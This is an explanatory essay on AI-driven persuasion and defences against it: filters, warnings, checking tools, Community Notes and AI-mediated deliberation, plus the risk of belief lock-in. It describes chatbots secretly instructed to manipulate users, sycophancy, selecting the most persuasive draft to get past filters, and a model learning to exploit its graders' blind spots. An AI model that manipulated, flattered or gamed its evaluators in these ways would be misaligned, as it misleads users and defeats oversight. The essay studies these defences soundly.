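The dictators are weaker evidence than they seem. They had parties, armed supporters and countries in turmoil, and people remember them rather than the many equally ambitious people who failed. Backing several candidates would also give an AI's opponents more chances to notice what it was doing. The essay begins with this objection from a friend of its author: societies push back, whereas a computer can be working normally one minute and hacked the next. "AI psychosis" shows that some people can come to believe strange things through a chatbot, but not that anyone could choose which things.

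Commenters on the essay add that the most extreme cases of persuasion involved much more than arguments. The cult leader Charles Manson used drugs and power games on his followers. Daryl Davis, a Black musician, got members of the Ku Klux Klan to leave, and one commenter doubts that he did so by rational argument alone. A chatbot can't do everything they did, but it can build a relationship over time. *Playing with the dials of belief* suggests that memory and a stable personality help chatbots persuade because they let themes recur and develop across conversations.

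Kokotajlo takes an intermediate position. He expects persuasion tools to improve gradually and defences to improve with them, leaving society somewhat worse at reasoning together. But he thinks small advantages could matter a great deal, and gives the example of a tool that makes ideas spread 10% better. If that advantage applied each time people passed a message on, after 20 rounds the message would have almost 7 times (1.1²⁰) as many new readers as an otherwise identical message. Real messages run out of new people to reach, so this exaggerates the effect.

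Kokotajlo also doubts that the truth would win if every side had equally good tools, because he hasn't seen this happen in two decades of widespread internet use. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives another reason for doubt. An AI may be able to persuade people without lying, by emphasising some evidence and ignoring the rest, and a debate between two AIs wouldn't necessarily expose this.

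### What the experiments can show about arbitrary conclusions

Nobody has tested a system as powerful as the one Wei Dai describes. The large experiments covered hundreds of political issues, but mostly ones on which reasonable people disagree, so they provide little evidence about whether AI can persuade people of absurd conclusions. Even on those issues, the AI in the 2026 experiments was impressively persuasive but far from able to convince everyone, since about half of the initial opponents still didn't support its position afterwards, and most of the effect then faded.

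The experiments on conspiracy theories come closer because chatbots argued for false conclusions as well as true ones. They show that chatbots can persuade people of false conclusions. But they don't establish the two rates in Nadia's calculation, which depend on all the arguments people meet and on who is paying to spread them.

A more direct experiment would use several hundred factual questions with known answers that participants couldn't look up. Researchers would randomly assign a chatbot to argue for the right or the wrong answer, then count how often it convinced people of each. They could repeat this with every new generation of models. If the success rate for wrong answers kept approaching the rate for right ones, that would be good evidence for Deller's argument. If people got better at rejecting wrong answers with practice, that would count in favour of vigilance.

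### Well-meant moral advice that is wrong

An AI could also spread a false conclusion when everyone involved is trying to find the right answer. Suppose a company wants to make its assistant better at ethics, so it has the model write moral arguments and asks philosophers to grade them. The model would learn to write arguments that philosophers find persuasive. If the philosophers share a blind spot, the model would learn to exploit it.

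Events can expose such a mistake when the question is factual. If the assistant wrongly predicts that the charge will clear Nadia's street, she can count the cars a year later. But she can't determine by counting whether it is fair to charge a cleaner as much as a banker, or how much inconvenience to drivers is justified for the sake of a child's health. An assistant could give millions of people the same eloquent but mistaken answer to these moral questions, and they might vote or rewrite laws accordingly. Formal proofs would help only a little, because a proof shows what follows from a moral assumption, not whether to accept the assumption.

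Wei Dai points out that people already disagree strongly about which arguments about values are better, and he expects AI to worsen this disagreement or at least not reduce it enough. He thinks a solution would probably require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how to answer philosophical questions, that was convincing enough for everyone to end up agreeing with it. But a sufficiently persuasive AI might get everyone to agree on a bad method, so agreement alone couldn't show that a method was right. Disagreement between separately developed AI systems would at least be a warning, though systems trained on similar texts and graded by similar people could easily make the same mistake.

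## AI filters and the risk of closed communities

If Nadia can't tell a sound argument from one that an AI has merely made convincing, she could have her own AI read her messages first. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) suggests that AI assistants could act as an "epistemic backstop" against some kinds of manipulation and deception. An AI filter is an assistant that does this by screening messages and media for its user. But it can also keep out good arguments that its user would benefit from hearing.

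### How a filter would work

Suppose a stranger writes to Nadia about the congestion charge. Before she sees the message, her filter predicts that reading it would probably lead her to sign a petition tonight, and then checks why. If the message would persuade her with a genuine traffic count, the filter lets it through. If it would frighten her with a description of her son struggling to breathe and an invented midnight deadline, the filter can block it or show it with a note that the deadline isn't real.

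Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended filters of this kind in an online exchange with Wei Dai. He expects the right response to depend on the attack. If a message would lead Nadia to a false conclusion, her filter should explain the error. If it threatens her, the filter should help her stick to her preferred policy on threats.

His main argument is that attack and defence need similar abilities. To pick a manipulative message, an attacker has to predict that it will probably make Nadia do something for a reason she wouldn't endorse. A filter as capable as the attacker can make the same prediction when the message arrives.

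In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes suggests a milder tool that would edit text and video to remove the charisma but keep the ideas. Such a tool would probably do little against today's chatbots, which seem to persuade people mostly by making many claims.

Besides using filters, Christiano would ignore most messages from strangers, and he expects people who want his attention to pay a deposit or accept legal liability for harm. Suppose a sender deposits £1 per message and loses it if anyone later shows that the message was manipulative. Even if this happened to only 5% of manipulative messages, a campaign that sent a million of them would lose £50,000, while an honest neighbour who sent one message would risk £1. But someone would have to decide what counts as manipulation, and political campaigns would have an incentive to accuse their rivals.

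Christiano acknowledges that a filter has to defend everywhere because an attacker can choose where to strike. He expects some people to be much better protected than others. He thinks the most easily manipulated would temporarily lose their influence over the future, and might regain it later through governments that still cared about them. That is an uncomfortable prospect for a democracy, where those people would still have votes. He thinks the problem isn't especially hard in principle, but may still be too hard for civilisation to cope with.

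### What early filters can detect

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as taking big financial risks. About half used an interface called DISARM, which labelled manipulative replies. They could click on a reply to see which words were manipulative, how the tactic might be working on them and what hidden aim it might serve. The DISARM users' beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than the control group's did.

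The chatbot planned its tactic and hidden aim before writing each reply. DISARM used that plan, which a real filter would not have. The researchers had also tried to detect manipulation from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately. A language model's labels barely agreed with theirs, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

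The experiment is therefore good evidence that explanations help once a filter has identified the persuader's tactic, but it also shows how hard the tactic can be to identify. Christiano's filter would instead predict a message's effect on the reader. That might be easier, but the experiment didn't test it.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that had no access to the chatbot's plans. Its 150 American participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot. Ten of the chatbot's 28 messages were scripted to be manipulative, for example by flattering the user or favouring a brand. For some participants, a separate model watched the conversation, and when it detected manipulation, a cartoon dog barked and asked them to think again. People who could dismiss the warning followed the manipulative recommendations 53.7% of the time,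 compared with 71.7% for people who had no warnings. For people who had to write a reply to the dog before continuing, the figure was 63.0%, which wasn't clearly different from either of the other two.

Four-fifths of all participants never flagged a manipulative message themselves, and the dog's warnings didn't detectably make people more likely to say afterwards that there had been manipulation. The warnings did lead people to follow less of the bad advice, which is useful, but some of them may just have deferred to the dog instead of the chatbot.

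The filter also raised many false alarms. In the group that could dismiss its warnings, it missed an average of 1.3 of the 10 scripted manipulations and flagged 4.1 of the 18 other messages, so about a third of its alarms were false. Manipulation is presumably much rarer in ordinary life, so a larger share of alarms would be false there. If 10 of every 1,000 messages were manipulative, a filter with the same error rates would catch about 9 of them and raise more than 200 false alarms. Nadia would soon stop paying attention to it. If it blocked messages instead of flagging them, she would lose over a fifth of her honest messages.

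It might help to train AI systems to recognise arguments that persuade people whether or not the conclusion is true, a proposal by Tom Davidson that Lukas Finnveden describes in Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024). This addresses the problem that a convincing argument may no longer be evidence for its conclusion. Researchers would have to train such a system on questions with known answers, but Finnveden is hopeful that its advice would also be useful on questions without them, such as those in philosophy.

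### Ten drafts and one message

Wei Dai asked Christiano how a filter would assess an attack that might involve no threat and no detectable error. The attacker tells his AI to talk to someone in his name, for years if necessary, until that person adopts a particular moral theory or ideology and starts spreading it. Each message looks like part of a normal conversation.

Suppose Nadia is discussing with an online acquaintance whether a charge on drivers is fair. He supports the charge, and his AI drafts ten replies that he could naturally have written himself. Each draft would shift her opinion towards the charge by a random amount, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If he sent one at random each time, the shifts would cancel out over a long conversation. But his AI predicts the effect of each draft and sends the one that would move her furthest towards his view. The largest of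 ten such shifts is about 1.54 on average, so each message moves Nadia about that far, even though an honest person could have written every word.

If Nadia's filter has information that he chose the best of ten drafts, it can subtract 1.54 from the effect it predicts. It could show her that this much of the message's effect comes from selection, and she could then try to discount it.

Christiano gives a more general version of this argument. Suppose Nadia's assistant donates money for her and tries to follow the views she would reach after ideal reflection, using her current opinions as evidence of those views. If the assistant has all the information the attacker has, the attacker can't predict which way his message will move its estimate. If he could predict that the estimate would rise, the assistant could have predicted this too, and would already have raised it. The message might still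 change Nadia's own opinion, but the assistant would then treat her opinion as weaker evidence.

But a filter usually has less information than the attacker, because it receives only the message he sent. The table shows the results if the filter always uses ten as the number of drafts.

| Drafts the sender wrote | Average shift from the most favourable draft | Shift left after subtracting 1.54 |
|---|---|---|
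| 1 | 0 | −1.54 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.70 |

An attacker who writes 1,000 drafts keeps more than half of his effect. But when an honest acquaintance writes a single draft, his message is discounted so heavily that Nadia ends up further from his view than if he had written nothing.

Christiano thinks a filter would detect after a few messages that the errors were all in the same direction. He is right if honest messages average zero, because the chance that four of them would average 1.54 or more is then only about one in a thousand.

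But the filter needs an accurate figure for how far honest messages would shift Nadia on average. Suppose the charge is fair and a friend of hers has good arguments for it. His messages might shift her by 1.54 on average without any selection, and the filter would have difficulty distinguishing him from the attacker.

Christiano accepts this point. A filter may identify which of two messages is more persuasive, but because it has no access to the unsent drafts, it can't tell whether a persuasive message is suspicious or just what a reasonable discussion would produce. He thinks this problem arises only when the right conclusion depends on information that other people have and the user and her AI lack, or when she has some other reason to defer to a process that includes those people. The concession is small only if such cases are rare, but learning what other people know is one of the main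 reasons to talk to them.

Selection can also hurt the person doing the selecting. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) analyses a mathematical model in which one side proposes a policy and the other responds. If the responder is bad at telling policies that benefit both sides from ones that harm her, both sides can do better with a random proposal than with the proposer's favourite. The proposer may even gain by committing not to find out which option suits him best. By the same logic, an honest campaigner might want a way to prove that she sent her first draft. She could also help her readers judge arguments better, the other remedy the paper considers.

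### Writing for the filter

Dai imagined a filter that might counter his attack by modelling the speaker. Nadia's neighbour would have an AI that predicts what she might naturally say. If she said something very different, it would treat this as a sign that another AI had manipulated her and was now using her to manipulate him.

People also change their minds for good reasons, sometimes in surprising directions. Suppose Nadia has thought for months about whether it is fair to charge a cleaner as much as a banker, and has reached a view nobody would have expected of her. When she is about to share it with her neighbour, her AI assistant warns that the message will make his filter more likely to block her. She might tone the message down or decide not to send it.

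Dai argues that if everyone used filters like this, moral and philosophical progress would depend more on the filters' predictions of what people would say than on what people actually thought. Mistakes in the first filters could then be permanent. If someone suggested a better model of how people change their minds, nobody could tell whether the suggestion was honest or an attack.

Christiano replied that he would look at what a message does to the reader instead of judging whether the speaker was malicious. That approach wouldn't penalise Nadia just for being unpredictable, but it wouldn't help her friend with the good arguments.

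He would also prefer people to leave the hardest moral questions until after the most dangerous period of AI development. In the meantime, they could tell their assistants not to treat messages from untrusted sources as evidence about what is good. He was concerned that people might keep arguing on the internet anyway and tell their AIs not to protect them. In politics they would have little choice but to keep arguing, since a council can't postpone every decision that involves fairness.

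Dai also worried that mistrust would make it hard for small communities to share what they had learned with anyone else, even if their members trusted one another and could still think things through together.

### How filters could lead to lock-in

Lock-in is a state in which good reasons can no longer change a person's or group's beliefs. Finnveden describes a simple way this could happen. People will probably let AI assistants choose much of what they read, and some will ask the assistants to keep them from ever adopting views they now consider reprehensible. Some of those views may be correct. A slave owner in 1800 could sincerely have asked for protection from abolitionism, and the filter would have shielded him from the arguments against slavery.

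Finnveden adds that communities may press their members to adopt filters that have this effect, even if the official purpose is different. A church might say its filter protects families from pornography, and a political group might say its filter protects members from harassment. Both could be sincere, but each filter could also remove most of the serious criticism of the group promoting it.

People might not correct the mistake later, because those who had lost the ability to judge arguments well might also be unable to recognise a better filter. Finnveden thinks this danger is greatest in areas such as ethics, where there are few objective standards. In the past, groups needed reasonably accurate beliefs to gain and keep influence, but if AI systems made all of a group's practical decisions, its members' beliefs could become much less accurate without reducing its influence.

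Christiano sees the same danger in his own plan to let AI systems handle competition while people think about what they want. He admits he is often grateful that some bad habits of thought will probably become obsolete, and he finds it "a bit scary" to imagine having to wait for people to snap out of them instead.

Barnes considers which beliefs highly persuasive AI would help spread. Ideologies whose followers are expected to recruit others and keep their children loyal already tend to grow, but recruitment often fails, children rebel, and ideas change as people pass them on. Such AI could remove many of these obstacles, so the ideologies whose followers worked hardest to spread them would succeed more reliably, whether or not they were true.

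Suppose two communities start with 1,000 members each. Neither gains converts, and each has just enough children to replace the adults. The first encourages its children to consider other views, and 80% of each generation stay. The second uses AI tutors and filters, and 98% stay. After ten generations, the first community has about 107 members (1,000 × 0.8¹⁰) and the second has about 817 (1,000 × 0.98¹⁰). The second is almost eight times as large, even if its beliefs are no truer than the first's.

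Barnes expects fear to strengthen this process. If parents think someone else's AI might manipulate their children, they have a good reason to allow only content that fits their own beliefs. In her most extreme scenarios, this leads to completely isolated ideological groups or stable authoritarian rule. Her examples include an AI preacher that helps people keep their faith and an AI coach that teaches them to be anti-racist and tells them when to criticise their friends. People would use both voluntarily, and both could make them more extreme.

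Some people already want to keep political opponents out of their families. Barnes cites 2016 surveys in which about 40% of Americans and 25% of Britons said they would be unhappy if their child married a supporter of the opposing party. But she warns that past worries about a general decline in reasoning have usually been wrong, and she considers persuasion a much smaller risk than AI systems that pursue power for themselves.

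These are predictions, and nobody has observed AI filters locking in a community's beliefs. Gooen (2025), in *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, calls his account speculative fiction. He asks whether AI systems that defend bad beliefs could outmatch those that offer good ones, and thinks a great deal of lock-in might happen within 30 years.

Christiano and Dai disagree about how much of its potential value the world could lose because people fail to think well about what they want, or because they adopt bad ideas and have AI lock them in. Dai thinks the loss could easily be more than half, while Christiano guessed about 20%. Neither figure rests on data. Christiano also called the ability to lock in a poor view one of his largest concerns about AI, apart from the problem of getting it to do what people intend.

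### A homeschooling group in the year 3000

Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, describes how lock-in could happen even if AI otherwise went fairly well. In his scenario, no AI system, person or government seizes power, and taxes on AI companies give everyone enough to live on. Governments roughly keep to today's norms. They don't force AI assistants to expose people to different views, but they also don't let people close themselves off completely.

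The outside world still becomes frightening. AI systems produce entertainment that is very good at holding attention, and social movements can test new ideas much faster than people can. Ordinary people also become worthwhile targets for manipulation. Today, only the very rich have to worry that someone clever is spending months working out how to get their money. If AI made that work cheap enough, a stranger who flirted with Nadia could be following a plan that an AI had put the equivalent of years into preparing.

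AI also makes it much easier to avoid the outside world. Religious parents who want to shield their children now have to check books and websites, find suitable teaching materials and live near like-minded families. Their children may later struggle to find good jobs. In Shlegeris's scenario, an AI could write ten thousand novels that fit a family's values and are as gripping as any bestseller. It could teach calculus very well without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child received. Nobody would need a job, so isolation would no longer lead to poverty.

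As outside media become more tempting and manipulative, parents have more reason to isolate their families, and AI makes isolation easier just as they start to want it. Outsiders who wanted to reach a closed community might then use more forceful persuasion, which would confirm the community's fears.

Shlegeris imagines a pastor who asks an AI how more contact with AI will affect his congregation. The AI answers that its members will lose their religion unless they deliberately use AI to defend it, and recommends filters, lessons that prepare children for doubt, and monitoring. Some families follow the advice. If medicine has also ended ageing, the same elders could still be in charge centuries later. In the scenario, a Christian homeschooling group still meets every Wednesday in the year 3000 and teaches that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old.

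Secular communities could do the same. A group of atheist parents could order novels in which every believer is a fool, and a tutor that never presents a good argument for religion. A political commune could have its assistants describe every opponent as a bigot or a traitor. The young-Earth example is easy to recognise as lock-in because most readers know the belief is false, but people are much less likely to notice when a filter protects a belief they share.

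Religious schooling doesn't always involve isolation either. In Baptist Standard's *Homeschooling's role in Christian nationalism examined*, Stephanie Rotramel describes teaching her three children at home with mostly Christian materials, but she also wants them to encounter diverse perspectives and planned to add other material for that purpose. An AI tutor could make this easier for her too, by giving her children a fair account of beliefs the family doesn't hold.

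So far, the outside world is nowhere near as dangerous as Shlegeris imagines. Eight weeks of covert persuasion barely changed people's opinions about basic income. But parents decide how much to isolate their children based on what they fear, so they could adopt strict filters long before the threat justifies them.

### Would honest assistants get through?

Shlegeris doubts that people will give up false beliefs once AI helps them to think carefully, though his friends tend to expect it. He thinks most people care more about a belief central to their identity than about believing what they would believe if they were wiser and better informed. If an AI told a devout Christian that her faith was unfounded, she would probably reject the AI, and a competitor would gladly sell her one that agreed with her. The same could happen with a committed socialist or libertarian whose assistant criticised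 the views her friendships were based on.

One of his critics gave the more practical reply that companies might sell assistants that protect users' beliefs, but probably not ones that stop users from ever talking to another assistant. Most people would therefore eventually talk to an honest assistant that cared about their welfare, perhaps out of curiosity. It wouldn't have to change their minds immediately, because it could persuade them to stay in touch and talk everything through over time.

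The experiments in which chatbots weakened conspiracy beliefs give this reply some support, but the people in them had agreed to take part. Accusations of partisan bias also made ChatGPT less persuasive, so a community that couldn't block an honest assistant could still teach its members to distrust it.

Shlegeris also points out that a family can't easily distinguish an honest assistant from a dishonest one trying to get their money, so it would be sensible for parents to have their own AI supervise any conversation their children had with either. Nadia's filter had the same difficulty telling her friend from the attacker. To people inside the community, a stranger who patiently tries to keep a conversation going looks dangerous whatever his motives.

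His critic wasn't very confident either, and thought the answer would depend on how far people could legally go in cutting someone off from other assistants. He expected some isolation, but would be surprised if it became common enough to fracture society.

### Should people be free to isolate themselves?

Other critics expect companies or governments to write rules for AI systems that prevent this kind of isolation. For example, an assistant might have to tell a child the age of the Earth if she asked, even if her parents had told it not to. Shlegeris accepts that such rules could happen but finds them illiberal, because someone would have to decide for everybody how people should reflect and when they should change their minds. The United States lets parents homeschool their children, and he sees AI-assisted isolation as a fairly natural extension of that freedom.

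Mandatory exposure is also risky in practice because whoever wrote the rules would decide which views everyone had to hear. A government could use the rules to spread its own ideology. A rule that made religious families listen to secular arguments would look more neutral to secular people than one that made secular families listen to religious arguments.

Christiano leans towards limiting some of the binding commitments that AI could make possible, a narrower restriction that he describes as paternalistic. Under such a rule, Nadia could tell her filter to hide every argument for the congestion charge, much as she can now choose a newspaper that never prints one. But she couldn't set the filter to refuse her own later requests to change it. This would protect her ability to reconsider without forcing her to listen to anyone.

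The case for intervention is stronger when parents choose the filter, because the child hasn't agreed to it. But parents have always influenced what their children believe, and a total ban on filtering would stop them from protecting a ten-year-old from real manipulation. One compromise would let parents filter but guarantee every child her own assistant at 18, which her parents couldn't access.

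Even then, she might never use it. If she had heard since childhood that outside assistants destroy people's faith, or turn them into bigots, she might choose to keep the old filter. And if her family would stop speaking to her for switching it off, a legal right to do so might not help her much.

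## Warnings, checking tools and public deliberation

Once a user has chosen an AI filter, it takes almost no effort to use, but it controls what she sees. Other defences let her see the message and are meant to help her judge it. A warning takes a few seconds to read, a checking tool requires some attention whenever she reads something, and public deliberation can take a weekend.

### Warnings before a conversation

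In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning only a few sentences long. They told people that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt the models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue.

In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if the person started near the middle of the scale. Some people in each experiment read the general warning first. In the second experiment, another group also learned which side the chatbot would take.

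Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37 to 60%). In the second experiment, the general warning reduced it by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5. That experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference. But if general warnings work about as well, schools or platforms could use them without knowing any chatbot's secret instructions.

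Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether the warning also led people to discount accurate information. Trust in generative AI fell by less than 1 point out of 100, a change indistinguishable from zero, so the warning doesn't seem to have put people off AI in general. The trust result doesn't show whether people resisted the chatbot's false claims more than its true ones.

This matters because a warning that weakens everything equally could leave people worse informed. Suppose 70% of persuasive conversations move people 10 points towards the truth and 30% move them 10 points away from it. The average gain is:

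0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points

If a warning halves every effect, the gain falls to 2 points. Such a warning would help only if most persuasive conversations were misleading.

The evidence is mixed on whether warnings make accurate information less persuasive. In one experiment in *Just the Facts*, researchers told some participants beforehand that the chatbot would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 for people who hadn't been told. The difference could easily be chance, and the researchers put the probability that the conversation kept at least half of its effect at 97% or more. But they didn't warn participants that the chatbot might be biased. When DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people about partisan bias, ChatGPT's accurate corrections lost about a quarter of their effect.

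### Why a label does less than a warning

Simply telling people that an AI wrote something has much less effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about its author. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no detectable difference.

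Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared an AI label with a fuller disclosure. Their 1,500 British participants each talked with a campaign's chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chatbot moved the group that saw no disclosure by 12.6 points and the group that saw a prominent AI label by 13.1. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including which side to argue, how to argue it and that it should hide its aim. The chatbot moved this group by only 6.3 points.

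One explanation is that people didn't need the label to know they had talked with an AI. At least 98% of each group knew this, and 30% of the group without a label remembered seeing one. But this can't explain why Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling had no detectable effect, because only 31% of the people who saw their unlabelled message thought an AI had written it.

A better explanation is that knowing who wrote a message tells readers little about its purpose. If Nadia learns that an AI wrote a case for the congestion charge, she still doesn't know whether someone told it to inform her or to persuade her. The fuller disclosure stated the AI's purpose, and people who read it argued back more.

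They also thought worse of the campaign and supported stronger penalties against it, so few campaigns are likely to publish their instructions voluntarily. The Debrief describes a study in which labels disclosing AI involvement backfired, making correct information seem less credible and misinformation more credible.

Warnings seem to do less against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner made them trust the chatbot slightly less, but it didn't reliably make them less sure they were right or more willing to make amends. A warning about a persuader gives people a reason to look for counterarguments, but people who have just been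 told they were right probably don't want any.

A warning about purpose supports people's own judgement by giving them a reason to trust or distrust the source while letting them decide what to believe. It doesn't help them check a particular claim, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suspect that its effect would weaken as people got used to it. Both parties could accept a general warning because it doesn't single out either side, though each would probably rather warn its supporters about the other side's AI.

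### Five tools and one claim

Checking a claim takes more work, and AI could do some of it. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes five tools. Suppose a councillor posts that a study "proves" a congestion charge cut children's asthma admissions by 30%.

The first tool would put context notes on misleading content anywhere on the web. AI would draft the notes and predict which ones a broad range of readers would find helpful. Under the councillor's post, Nadia might read that the 30% fall happened at one hospital over one summer, and that admissions across the city fell by 6%.

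A second tool would highlight misleading rhetoric. It would split the post into claims, compare them with the study and underline "proves", because the study found only that the charge and the fall happened together. A third would track the reliability of public figures by checking their past factual claims against sources, their predictions against events and their promises against their actions. It might show that this councillor is usually right about budgets and often wrong about health.

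The fourth tool tests AI systems for what Forethought calls epistemic virtue, which includes honesty about uncertainty and resistance to flattery. Before Nadia asks a chatbot about the study, testers would have asked it the same question, once posing as a supporter of the charge and once as an opponent. They would publish how much its answer changed. The last tool would trace a claim to its source. It would follow the 30% figure from the post back through a newspaper and a press release to the hospital's own data, and show where the words "at one hospital" disappeared.

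Forethought estimated in December 2025 that adding a note to a short post would cost roughly 1 to 10 cents, which is trivial if thousands of people read it. Highlighting everything one person reads would cost at least $1 an hour and possibly hundreds of dollars.

Tracing would help Nadia's own judgement most, because she could look at the hospital's figures herself. A reliability score would help it least, since she would be trusting the score's designer instead of the councillor. Highlighting falls somewhere in between. It gives her a reason she can assess, but even the researchers who built DISARM agreed only moderately on which replies were manipulative. People may also need such tools permanently. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking with an AI made people believe less misinformation but gave them no lasting skill at recognising it.

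Forethought thinks most of this is already technically possible, and that getting people to use and trust it is harder. Few people will look for such a tool, so it would probably have to come with a browser or social network they already use. A politician with a bad score would have a strong incentive to call the tool biased and promote a rival one. Nadia's party could then end up with a tracker that mostly catches the other party's mistakes.

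Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* adds that a mediocre tool could win people's trust early and keep it by recommending itself over better ones. The essay recommends open tools that outsiders can audit. Most people would still have to rely on an auditor, though, preferably one their own side trusts.

### Community Notes and the bridging rule

Context notes already exist on X as Community Notes. The requirement that volunteers who usually disagree must agree on a note is called the bridging rule. To apply it, the algorithm learns each volunteer's viewpoint from their past ratings. In a simplified version, it then explains each rating as:

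rating = note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

Suppose the viewpoint is −1 for left-leaning raters and +1 for right-leaning raters, and three-quarters of the raters lean left. The table shows what happens to two notes.

| Note | Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | Simple vote | Helpfulness after removing slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
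| A | 90% | 10% | 70% | 0.50 |
| B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.65 |

Note A wins a simple vote because it has more supporters than opponents. In the formula, its popularity comes from a slant of −0.4, so the bridging rule ranks note B higher.

The rule measures agreement across political divides rather than truth. If opponents of the congestion charge reject every note that reflects well on it, even an accurate one may never appear. The notes that do appear have a good record, though. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, and another in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared.

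Since September 2025, outsiders have been able to run AI systems that write notes for X's Community Notes, though human volunteers still decide which notes appear. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) found that AI wrote 7.4% of all notes in the first seven months, and that 18% of the AI notes were shown publicly, more than double the rate for human notes. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes visible in the first three weeks of May 2026. Miller and colleagues report that a single system, the Community Writer, produced 52% in June.

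The AI notes seem to add to human work more than they replace it. Among posts with a displayed note in June, 42% had no notes proposed by humans, and 30% had none proposed by AI. Miller and colleagues work for the company that runs Community Notes and built the Community Writer, so independent evidence is useful. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all judged AI notes more favourably than human ones, though the advantage was small or absent on posts about AI-generated content.

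The Community Writer selects notes for approval at every stage. Two versions of Grok each draft up to three notes for a post, and other models pick the drafts that volunteers are most likely to approve. The system deletes notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after only three ratings. This resembles the attacker who sends the most persuasive of ten drafts, except that people from both camps have to approve the result. If Grok and the raters share a blind spot, about half of the displayed notes could have it too.

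Readers who accept a note without opening its sources are trusting the volunteers and, increasingly, Grok. The volunteers get more practice at judging claims than these readers do, especially if they write notes. AI could help them without writing the notes for them. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes a study of more than 800 people in which those who got critical feedback from an AI were more likely to write better notes.

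Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar systems. In a divided public, the bridging rule's main attraction is that neither party can get a note displayed on its own. But one party could also block every note if its supporters stopped rating notes or rejected them all.

### Proving that a rater is a person

The bridging rule would also fail if one operator ran enough convincing accounts on both sides to fake agreement. Proof of personhood is meant to prevent this. An organisation would check Nadia's passport or scan her iris, confirm that she hadn't registered before and give her a digital credential. She could then use cryptography to prove to a website that she is a unique person without revealing her name.

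The organisation would still have to handle passports or iris scans, and Nadia can't replace her iris if someone steals the data. A badly designed system could also let a company or government connect her anonymous comments to her. People who distrust those institutions might refuse to register and go unheard online. The credential would limit how many accounts an operator could run, but it wouldn't stop real people from pasting in AI-written comments or renting out their credentials. The credential would help Nadia judge how many people hold a view, provided she trusts the organisation that checks them.

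### The Habermas Machine

Public deliberation asks more of people than any of these tools. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator for it, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. If Nadia and four neighbours used it to discuss the charge, the process would take about 15 minutes:

1. Each person writes a short opinion and the reasons for it.
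2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a ranked-choice count of these predicted votes selects the best few.
4. The group ranks the selected statements, and everyone writes criticisms of the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to draft and select revised statements. The group ranks these too, then chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

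The way of counting votes matters. Suppose the five neighbours rank three statements as follows.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Adopt the charge | One-year trial | Reject the charge |
| 2 | Reject the charge | One-year trial | Adopt the charge |
| 1 | One-year trial | Adopt the charge | Reject the charge |

The trial has the fewest first choices, but it beats each alternative by three votes to two. A method that compares statements in pairs, like the Habermas Machine's, therefore selects the trial. If three people had put adoption first, adoption would have won, so the method finds compromises but doesn't protect a minority from a united majority.

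The criticism round seems to give minorities more influence. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised statements gave minority views more weight than that.

In the 2024 experiments, the 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. That is a modest margin. More importantly, disagreement within groups fell when the AI mediated but not when people talked without a mediator. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly that reflected the British population.

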